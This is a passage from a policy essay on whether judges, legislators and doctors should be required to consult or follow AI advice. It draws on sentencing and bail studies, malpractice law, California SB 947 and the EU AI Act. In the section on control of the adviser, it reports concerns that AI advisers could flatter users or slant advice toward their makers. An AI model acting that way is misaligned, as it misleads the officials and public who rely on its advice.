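An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend is answering a question of fact. One that recommends jail has also decided how much risk is too much. Suppose that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend is *k* times as bad as jailing someone who would not have. If *p* is the probability of reoffending, jail does less expected harm when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

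*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The cut-off is 20 percent if *k* is 4 and 10 percent if *k* is 9. Two tools could therefore both predict a 15 percent risk for a defendant, yet the one that sets *k* at 4 would recommend release and the one that sets it at 9 would recommend jail. Somebody chose *k*, perhaps without realising it. When a language model's output is "detain" followed by three paragraphs of reasons, it may not include the value of *k* that the answer implies.

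Even this calculation assumes that preventing crime is the only aim of sentencing. The Wisconsin court listed four: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. COMPAS assesses treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, and the court called it a "poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence. A man who killed his abusive father may pose almost no danger to anyone else. A risk score can't determine whether he should still serve ten years, and a judge who had to follow the score would have to ignore that question.

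John Danaher gave the political version of this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He modelled his argument on David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand them. In his view, algorithms too complex for people to follow reduce participation and understanding, even if the results improve. He considers two responses, resisting such systems and adapting to them by helping people keep up, and doubts that either would work without giving up other things we value.

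This argument is strongest against a rule that legislators must follow AI advice, because voters elect them mostly to choose ends. It can also apply to a requirement to consult. If members of parliament receive an assessment that none of them can evaluate, they are free to reject it but have no sensible way to decide whether they should. But Danaher worries about dependence on algorithms, which can grow without any rule. Legislators who quietly follow a chatbot's advice on how to vote have given up as much as those compelled by a rule, and voters may never find out, whereas a public rule can be debated and repealed.

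The best reply is to separate facts from values by requiring only forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office already estimates what bills would cost without recommending how to vote. A court could likewise receive a probability of reoffending without a recommended sentence, and a legislature could publish the value of *k* that it wants judges to use.

But choosing what to predict, and from which facts, also involves values. A tool trained on arrests measures police activity as well as crime. In *Loomis*, the court approved of a tool taking sex into account because men reoffend more often than women on average, so including sex makes the tool more accurate. Loomis argued that an accurate generalisation isn't necessarily a lawful one. An equal protection claim would have tested that point directly, but he hadn't brought one, so the court did not address it. Whether one man should face closer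 supervision because other men reoffend is a question of fairness, and a judge who sees only the final score can't tell that someone has already decided it.

A forecast-only rule therefore greatly reduces this problem but does not remove it. It works best when the forecast comes with a plain statement of what the tool predicts and which facts it uses, so that people can give the forecast less weight when it leaves out some of the decision's aims.

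### Control of the adviser

Anyone who can alter a compulsory AI adviser can influence decisions without bribing or appointing any decision-makers. Suppose judges decide a million cases a year and someone secretly changes the AI's recommendation in 2 percent of them. If judges accept 60 percent of the altered recommendations, they will follow altered advice in 12,000 cases a year.

| Rule | Altered recommendations that judges see | Decisions changed |
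|---|---|---|
| Judges may use the AI, and half of them do | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| All judges must consult it | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| All judges must follow it | 20,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, making consultation compulsory doubles the number of decisions the person changes. It also removes a safeguard, because judges can no longer avoid an adviser they distrust.

This influence can be open. China's courts require judges to search for similar past cases in some situations, and Luo found that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as "similar". That definition can strongly influence the sentence. Suppose a first-time offender steals food worth 500 yuan. The judge may see prison terms if the software groups the case with other thefts of the same value, but warnings if it groups the case with other first offences committed out of need. Luo reports that judges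 begin with the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it, and that judges in one Jiangsu court called an AI drafting system "multiple-choice justice".

The company that makes an AI adviser may also have a stake in the decision. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagined officials asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, which built it, and receiving advice that suited the company. The officials would have good reason to doubt that advice, even if it was correct. If they could choose their adviser, they could ask a rival's model instead, but a law that named one model would take away that option.

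In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help people and governments coordinate to avoid catastrophe, but lists six ways this could fail. Advisers might flatter each user's existing beliefs. People might be unable to check whether the advice is wise. The makers' biases might affect the advice, and Goldhaber notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. Many groups will falsely claim that their AI is truthful, which Goldhaber calls "truth-washing". Reliance on advisers might slowly disempower people. And trustworthy advisers might take longer to build than clever ones.

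Compulsion could reduce flattery, because the makers of a single official adviser have less reason to please each user than the makers of a personal chatbot do. But it would probably make truth-washing worse, because a company that persuaded the government to certify its model would win a guaranteed audience. Goldhaber also warns that if someone builds an adviser to reach a chosen conclusion, people will stop trusting it and it can no longer help them coordinate. A legislature that writes the specification for its own compulsory adviser will find it hard not to build in the conclusions it favors.

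The more readily people accepted a biased adviser's advice, the more decisions it could change. A compulsory adviser always addresses the exact question the person is about to decide, and the rule requiring its use suggests that the advice deserves attention. Users may also think it is neutral. But judges who know the law and have the case file may well be hard to persuade.

Supporters of compulsion can point out that somebody always controls what decision-makers read. Civil servants choose which papers reach a minister, and a clerk's summary can be slanted too. An AI is in some ways easier to check. Auditors can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only the name of the company that a proposed rule would affect, and see whether it is biased toward its maker. They can't test a civil servant this way. Shulman similarly argues that AI could be made more transparent than people.

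These checks would help, but only if the government lets outsiders carry them out and publish what they find. A country with independent courts and an active opposition might allow this. Where the same leaders choose the adviser, define its standards and punish those who ignore it, an audit offers little protection. A requirement to consult should therefore at least let people choose between several approved advisers, made by different companies, and require a public log of changes to each one. Having several advisers would also limit the damage if one turned out to be biased.

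### Laws that push the other way

Some legislatures now restrict how far people may rely on AI advice. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed a law on automated decisions at work, effective July 1, 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

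The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Once an employee shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, which is small for a large company, though a court can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

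A company in California could still require managers to consult an AI before dismissing anyone. It could hardly require them to follow a recommendation to dismiss, because the reviewer must be free to reject the output. The law does much less to stop a company from making managers follow advice in the employee's favour. A company could probably forbid managers to dismiss anyone the system rated satisfactory, because those employees would not face the discipline that the law regulates.

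The weakest part of the law is its definition of corroboration, which lets the reviewer use the same data that the system used. If a faulty clock recorded an employee as late 40 times, a reviewer who counts the entries will find 40 late arrivals and confirm the dismissal. The law suggests other evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but doesn't require any of it. An April 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature describes a stricter version, which called for an independent investigation whenever a system's output helped with such a decision. Legislators later weakened it. They may have wanted to avoid a veto; according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), the governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

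*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and the courts. It requires companies to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation.

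That last power could conflict even with a requirement to consult the AI, if the person making the decision is also the overseer. The conflict with a requirement to follow the AI's advice is clearer. Article 14 mainly covers how companies build and supply a system, so it doesn't directly forbid a hospital to buy one with an override button and then discipline anyone who presses it. But another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary authority, and a hospital that punished every override would struggle to show that it had done so.

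Telling people about automation bias may not achieve much, given the earlier finding that training and instructions don't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A caseworker who has to clear 60 files by Friday, for example, still has a reason to accept the AI's answer after seeing an on-screen warning.

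These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks beforehand. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and justice. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028.

Article 14's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 40 percent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16 percent. In practice they would look at the same photograph and make some of the same mistakes, so both would accept more than 16 percent. The Act lets EU or national law waive the second check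 for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, although a false match in their work can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

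## Leaving the matter to negligence law and professional standards

A middle position between compulsion and complete freedom is to rely on negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by taking too little care. Under this approach, no statute or employer orders anyone to use AI, but a professional who harms someone by failing to use a proven tool may have to pay damages. The law expects a certain level of care, known as the "standard of care". For a doctor, it is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. The standard changes as medicine changes, so courts could come to expect doctors to use AI without any new legislation.

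### How the law can outrun custom

In the best-known American example, the tugboats Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two barges sank. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because their masters had heard radio weather forecasts. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radios on board belonged to the crews and didn't work.

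In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Hand (1932) agreed with the trial court that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radios. Their owner could fairly say that carriers had no general custom of supplying radios, since only one company did and the rest left it to their crews. But radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote, in a passage reproduced in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and concluded that "courts must in the end say what is required".

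This is a precedent for a duty to consult, because a radio only supplies a forecast. A master who heard the forecast and sailed on could still have argued that the decision was reasonable.

In a 1947 case, Hand gave a rule for deciding which precautions the law requires. Leaving one out is negligent if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose an AI reading of a brain scan costs $20 and finds one extra treatable bleed in every 10,000 scans. If a missed bleed does $500,000 of harm, each reading prevents $50 of harm on average, so a hospital that skips it is negligent. If the AI finds only one extra bleed in 50,000 scans, each reading prevents $10 of harm and the hospital can reasonably do without it. False alarms would lower the benefit in both cases.

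American courts were slower to second-guess doctors, who could usually defend themselves by showing that they had done what other doctors did. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) reports that this protection has weakened, and that by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by reasonable care instead of custom. In 1974 Washington's supreme court held that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although their profession didn't routinely test people that young. Other courts did not directly follow that ruling.

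Professional bodies can also change the standard. An American Heart Association working group endorsed automated defibrillators in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use, and the devices became the standard of care for first responders.

The law can also adopt a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but juries continued to find doctors liable in cases about monitoring, and hospitals still use it in about 85 percent of American births.

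### When the machine becomes the standard

Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to require AI quickly once it diagnoses some conditions measurably better than doctors do. A hospital can send its scans to a program running elsewhere instead of installing an expensive machine. Hospitals and insurers would then insist on AI to avoid being sued.

At first, doctors would check the AI's results. But paying for both AI and doctors is expensive, so hospitals would employ fewer doctors and give each of them more cases, until doctors had time to catch only obvious mistakes. A doctor who overruled the AI would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", because the AI would have the better record. Eventually, using AI alone might satisfy the standard of care.

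If doctors stop judging independently, the AI itself could get worse. Developers have often trained diagnostic systems on scans labelled by doctors, but new records would then mostly contain the AI's own conclusions. Suppose an AI regularly mistakes a rare tumour for a harmless cyst. If doctors accept the diagnosis and record a cyst each time, the next model trained on those records will learn the same mistake. Froomkin and colleagues call medicine's dependence on a single mechanised approach a "diagnostic monoculture".

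Hospitals could partly avoid this closed loop by training AI on what later happened to patients, but those records can also mislead. Froomkin and colleagues describe a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because so many of them had survived. They had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The danger of a closed loop is therefore greatest for conditions where nobody later learns what was wrong with the patient, or where treatment hides how ill the patient was.

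#### Their proposed remedy

Froomkin and colleagues reject excusing doctors who don't use AI, because patients would lose the benefit of better diagnoses and hospitals would still have financial reasons to replace doctors. They take a narrow exception more seriously, under which doctors must consult the AI but are liable for overruling it only if they are grossly negligent. This would remove most of doctors' fear of overruling the AI, but Froomkin and colleagues think it would lead them to do so too often.

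Froomkin and colleagues prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. AI alone would never meet that standard, however accurate it became. A patient could still sue over a careless override, but the doctor would not be negligent merely for disagreeing with the machine. They admit that this would be expensive and that "meaningful" is vague, and they expect courts to work out its meaning case by case.

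The remedy would keep doctors employed, but it might not produce much useful training data. The AI learns something new only from overrides that turn out to be right. In the earlier example of 100 cases, a doctor who accepts 60 percent of the wrong advice supplies about three such corrections. If doctors make an accurate AI's diagnoses worse, as the JAMA essay argues, the law would also be requiring worse care for today's patients to protect the quality of future care.

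### Whether doctors already have this duty

English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, concludes that doctors have no general duty to follow AI at present, and that an AI's better average score should not create one. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, or do well for a particular patient.

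Berz argues that a duty could arise if a tool meets three conditions:

- Regulators have approved it, and the doctor is using it for its intended purpose.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made its recommendation.

A doctor who then departed from the advice would need a good reason, such as evidence that the tool works poorly for patients like the one being treated. Unease would not be enough. Courts and professional bodies would in effect have required doctors to explain departures, without any statute.

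The third condition is the most debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. They could trust a well-tested AI for the same reason. But a doctor who knows why the AI reached its answer is more likely to notice if it missed something, so the condition makes more sense for a duty to follow the advice than for a duty to look at it.

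Others expect the law to go further. The law firm Kennedys writes that it would not be "a great leap" for an English doctor's duty to include using effective AI, or even deferring to it. Doctors might also have to tell patients about AI options for diagnosis and treatment.

According to an opinion piece in The American Bazaar, Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who has invested in AI companies, suggested that failing to ask AI for a second opinion could one day be malpractice. The piece objects that people expect more of AI than the evidence supports. It cites a test in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, was right on only about 34 to 40 percent of complex specialist cases. That is too low for a tool that settles the diagnosis, but a second opinion can be useful even if it is often wrong. The piece also doesn't report how doctors did on the same cases.

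As of late 2026, no court is known to have imposed a duty to use AI advice. Berz found no general duty of this kind in English law. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, still had too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

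### Liable either way

A doctor who consults AI can be sued for rejecting good advice or for accepting bad advice. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* predicted that doctors would respond by using AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. The scholars reasoned that the law protects standard treatment, so a doctor who accepted unusual advice would take a legal risk.

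Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023.

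| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Five times standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Five times standard | Five times standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Five times standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, jurors rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI supported the dose given, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Jurors therefore gave more weight to the AI's advice than to standard practice, contrary to the scholars' prediction. In 2023, the AI's support still had the larger effect, but both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for the standard dose.

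Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, these doctors gave an average rating of 6.03 for accepting the advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. Relying on experts instead of jurors may therefore not remove the pressure to agree with AI.

#### Missed bleeds and tumours

Radiology experiments found a larger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters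 when the AI had found it. In the chest case, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 63.5 percent held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the cancer, and 78.7 percent when it had found it.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were mistaken. AZmed reports that when only the AI had found the bleed, the share fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent once jurors learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. A more accurate AI would probably give radiologists less protection, since jurors would have less reason to excuse someone for ignoring it.

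In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's team also tested whether the way radiologists work with the AI affects how often they are blamed. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that this fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice. Hospitals could protect their staff by requiring a second reading, but this would take some of the time that AI saves. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

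These experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of a story, so they are good evidence of what affects jurors' first reactions. They are weaker evidence about verdicts, because real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial.

### Case-by-case judgment or defensive medicine

The main attraction of negligence law is its flexibility. A court can consider how well a particular tool worked, what it cost and whether it suited the patient. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that Canadian courts also consider a doctor's training, setting and resources, so they could excuse a rural clinic that had no access to a tool. Legislatures don't have to choose one product for everyone, and the standard can change when a better product appears.

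But courts see a skewed sample of decisions. If a doctor rightly rejects bad advice, the patient is unharmed and nobody sues, but if the doctor wrongly rejects good advice, the case can end in a trial where the AI's correct answer is evidence against the doctor. Radiology Business quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, as warning that a radiologist who wrongly rejects the AI's finding will have that disagreement "used against" them, which pushes radiologists towards agreeing.

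The brain-bleed results give a rough idea of how this could distort a decision. Suppose jurors would blame 73 percent of doctors who wrongly reject AI advice and 50 percent of those who wrongly accept it. If both mistakes would do equal harm, a doctor thinking only of the patient should override the AI whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong, but one thinking only of blame should wait until that chance exceeds 59 percent. The pressure to accept a warning is probably greater still, because a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to another test.

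Following AI advice defensively, for fear of being sued, can still help patients whose doctors use AI badly, but it would worsen the decisions of doctors who use it well. In the example of 100 cases, a doctor who accepts 60 percent of sound corrections and 40 percent of wrong advice scores 77.6. If fear of being sued raises those shares to 90 and 80 percent, the score rises to 79.8. A doctor who judges the advice better, accepting 80 percent of sound corrections and 20 percent of wrong advice, scores 82.8, but falls to 79.8 if the same fear raises the shares to 90 and 80 percent.

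It isn't yet clear how strongly doctors react to this pressure. Those interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with AI, but that doesn't show they would change a diagnosis. Hospitals and insurers may have more influence, because they can turn a vague fear of lawsuits into a firm rule. Caesar (2026), in *AI and malpractice risk*, already lists whether a doctor overrode the AI, and why, among the details that medical records may need to include. If hospitals require an explanation only for overrides, staff who override the AI will face the same extra work as a Virginia judge who departs from the worksheet.

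Courts could reduce the pressure on doctors to follow AI advice by telling jurors the AI's error rates and by treating a reasoned override as acceptable care even when it turns out badly. Professional bodies could recommend that doctors consult a tool while stating plainly that they may reject its advice. These protections could let negligence law encourage doctors to use good tools without making them obey. Otherwise, the law will probably do more to get doctors to consult AI than to protect their freedom to disagree with it.

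This approach also works only where the injured person can sue. A defendant generally can't sue a judge for ignoring a risk score, and nobody can sue voters for ignoring a forecast. For courts, legislatures and referendums, leaving the matter to negligence law would mean no requirement.

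## Whether required advice makes individual decisions better

Negligence law can pressure people to use an AI tool, but whether this helps depends on what they do with the advice. In most studies of real decisions in courts, hiring offices and clinics, people who received AI advice changed some of their decisions, but outcomes did not measurably improve.

### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

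Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing worksheets for some nonviolent felonies in July 2002. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to free beds for violent offenders, who were about to serve longer terms. The score covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent record and for whom the ordinary guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total was low enough, they ticked a box recommending "diversion", which meant probation or, for some offenders facing prison, a shorter jail term.

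Judges had to consider the worksheets but could reject a recommendation for diversion without giving written reasons. A low score only widened the range of sentences that counted as following the guidelines, so a judge complied either by granting diversion or by imposing the ordinary prison term. In practice, judges only had to consult the score, whereas they had to give reasons for departing from the guidelines. They followed the guidelines in about 80 percent of cases but granted only 44 percent of the recommended diversions. The requirement to give reasons may explain part of that gap, though the two kinds of recommendation also involve different decisions.

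Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who qualified for a score with offenders who didn't, before and after the score was introduced. They also compared people who scored just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar people who scored just above it. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, so the score influenced judges. But the overall rate of incarceration stayed the same. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, although the legislature had introduced the score only to recommend leniency.

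Imprisoning high-risk offenders instead of low-risk ones should still have reduced crime. But in the main comparison, the share of offenders convicted of another felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most alternative calculations showed no significant change. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

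Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while having been locked up as an adult five or more times added only 9. Judges, however, were more lenient with young offenders. Among offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score with machine learning and found that it didn't predict when judges would depart from the official one, so there is no sign that judges were spotting risks the official score had missed. They probably thought that a 20-year-old deserved less punishment, and a prediction of reoffending can't show that they were wrong.

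Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young offenders would have received longer sentences. In the 2019 version of the paper, the likelihood of incarceration for offenders under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, rather than the actual 4 points. Their sentences would have grown by about 50 percent relative to those of older offenders, rather than the actual 12 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the published simulation implied slightly more reoffending. That estimate is rough because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

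Legislators wanted to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders, and by that standard requiring judges to follow the score would have worked better than requiring them only to consult it. Someone who thinks youth should count in an offender's favour could reasonably prefer the judges' decisions.

Judges also followed the score less over time, granting 45 to 50 percent of the recommended diversions in the early years and 35 to 40 percent later. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and one judge told interviewers, "I also don't go to psychics". Courts didn't always complete the form, and only about 70 percent of the offenders who appeared eligible had a score on record. Some of the others were probably ineligible, but officials said staff were more likely to skip the form when the two sides had already agreed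 on a sentence.

A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended range, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24 percent shorter. Several judges offered Stevenson and Doleac the explanation that a low score gave them something to point to if they passed a lenient sentence and the offender committed another crime.

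Requiring judges to consult advice can achieve little when the advice contains almost no information, as in Pennsylvania. In July 2020 the state began requiring its criminal courts to consult a risk tool at sentencing. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the display to a small box. It reads "Additional Information" if the offender is at low or high risk, meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report, and "NA" for everyone else. Because the label is the same for low and high risk, a judge can't tell from the box which one applies.

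The commission's own early analysis also found no effect on sentences. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. But those who did probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, so the others are unlikely to have used the tool more.

### Bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. The state had used some form of risk score inconsistently since the 1970s. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and set a default, which they could overrule, of releasing defendants at low or moderate risk without money bail.

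Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the results in a brief for the American Constitution Society. If judges had always followed the default, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years had fallen below its level before the law. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70 percent of these defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. The brief compares the whole state before and after the law, so other changes around 2011 could have affected the figures.

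In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), the economist Alex Albright separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk score behind it. The judges studied already received risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation against money bail, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. The recommendation added no new information about risk, yet the rate of lenient bail decisions for these defendants rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the rate for high-risk defendants.

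That increase is much larger than the 4-point rise in releases, partly because the two studies measure different outcomes. Some defendants would pay money bail and go home anyway, so a judge who doesn't require it of them makes a more lenient decision without adding a release.

Albright thinks the recommendation worked because judges could share the blame for a released defendant's crimes with the legislature that designed it. Shulman expects public AI advice to protect ministers in the same way, and the Kentucky case is some of the best evidence that it can. But Albright inferred the judges' motive from the pattern of their decisions. Black defendants also benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

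Kentucky also had a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme covered different defendants from the 2011 law, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the automatic rule produced the large drop in detention that the overridable default was supposed to produce.

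### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most rigorous evidence from courts comes from the first randomised trial of risk scores in real criminal cases, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts whether an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, based on their age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signed promise to return.

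In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The trial therefore compared always showing the judge the advice with never showing it, which is close to testing a requirement to consult it.

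Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report how often the judge and the tool agreed in the trial's interim data:

| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended release, judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

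The advice raised agreement by fewer than 6 cases in 100. Judges required cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw the advice.

As with defendants in jail, nobody can observe how someone who had to pay bail would have behaved if released on a promise, but random assignment provides a way round this. Suppose a judge makes an error by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash from someone who would not have committed one. Errors of the first kind are visible. Errors of the second kind are not, but the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. If judges in one group release one more of these people per 100 cases, they must also have required cash from one fewer. So the difference in total errors equals

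(difference in released people who offend) − (difference in released people who don't).

By this formula, the counts in Imai and colleagues show that errors were just under 2 percentage points lower when judges saw the advice. Released people who committed a new crime made up 21.3 percent of cases with the advice and 22.4 percent without it, while released people who committed no new crime made up 53.1 percent with it and 52.4 percent without it. For missed court dates, the same calculation shows that errors were just under 1 point higher with the advice.

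Chance could easily produce differences this small, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the advice did not significantly improve judges' decisions. But with about 950 cases in each group, chance could move the result by roughly 7 points in either direction, so the trial is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a modest one.

Following the tool in every case would probably have made decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than judges about missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judges saw its advice. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model they tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse than the judges.

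These results give both kinds of error equal weight. The tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, so some of its errors may come from a strict cut-off rather than poor predictions. Imai and colleagues note that its recommendations may be too harsh unless a county considers new crimes and missed court dates serious enough.

### Judges and managers who overrule the advice

Averages can hide large differences in how well people override AI advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

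To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected facts from the case reports, such as whether a defendant was homeless or had an address in another state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that these facts helped a machine-learning model predict the successful judges' decisions. Those judges were much less likely than the others to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Unsuccessful judges more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

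Bishop and Trout's warning about selective defection therefore applies to most of these judges but not all. A court could try to limit overrides to judges with a good record, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group may have included about six people.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that bail judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide instead could have reduced failures to appear and other pretrial offences by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent.

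Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such simulations exaggerate the gains, because they count a judge's deliberate leniency towards a young defendant as a mistake. The objection is weaker here than in Virginia, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But judges may still be lenient with young defendants when the law gives no grounds for it.

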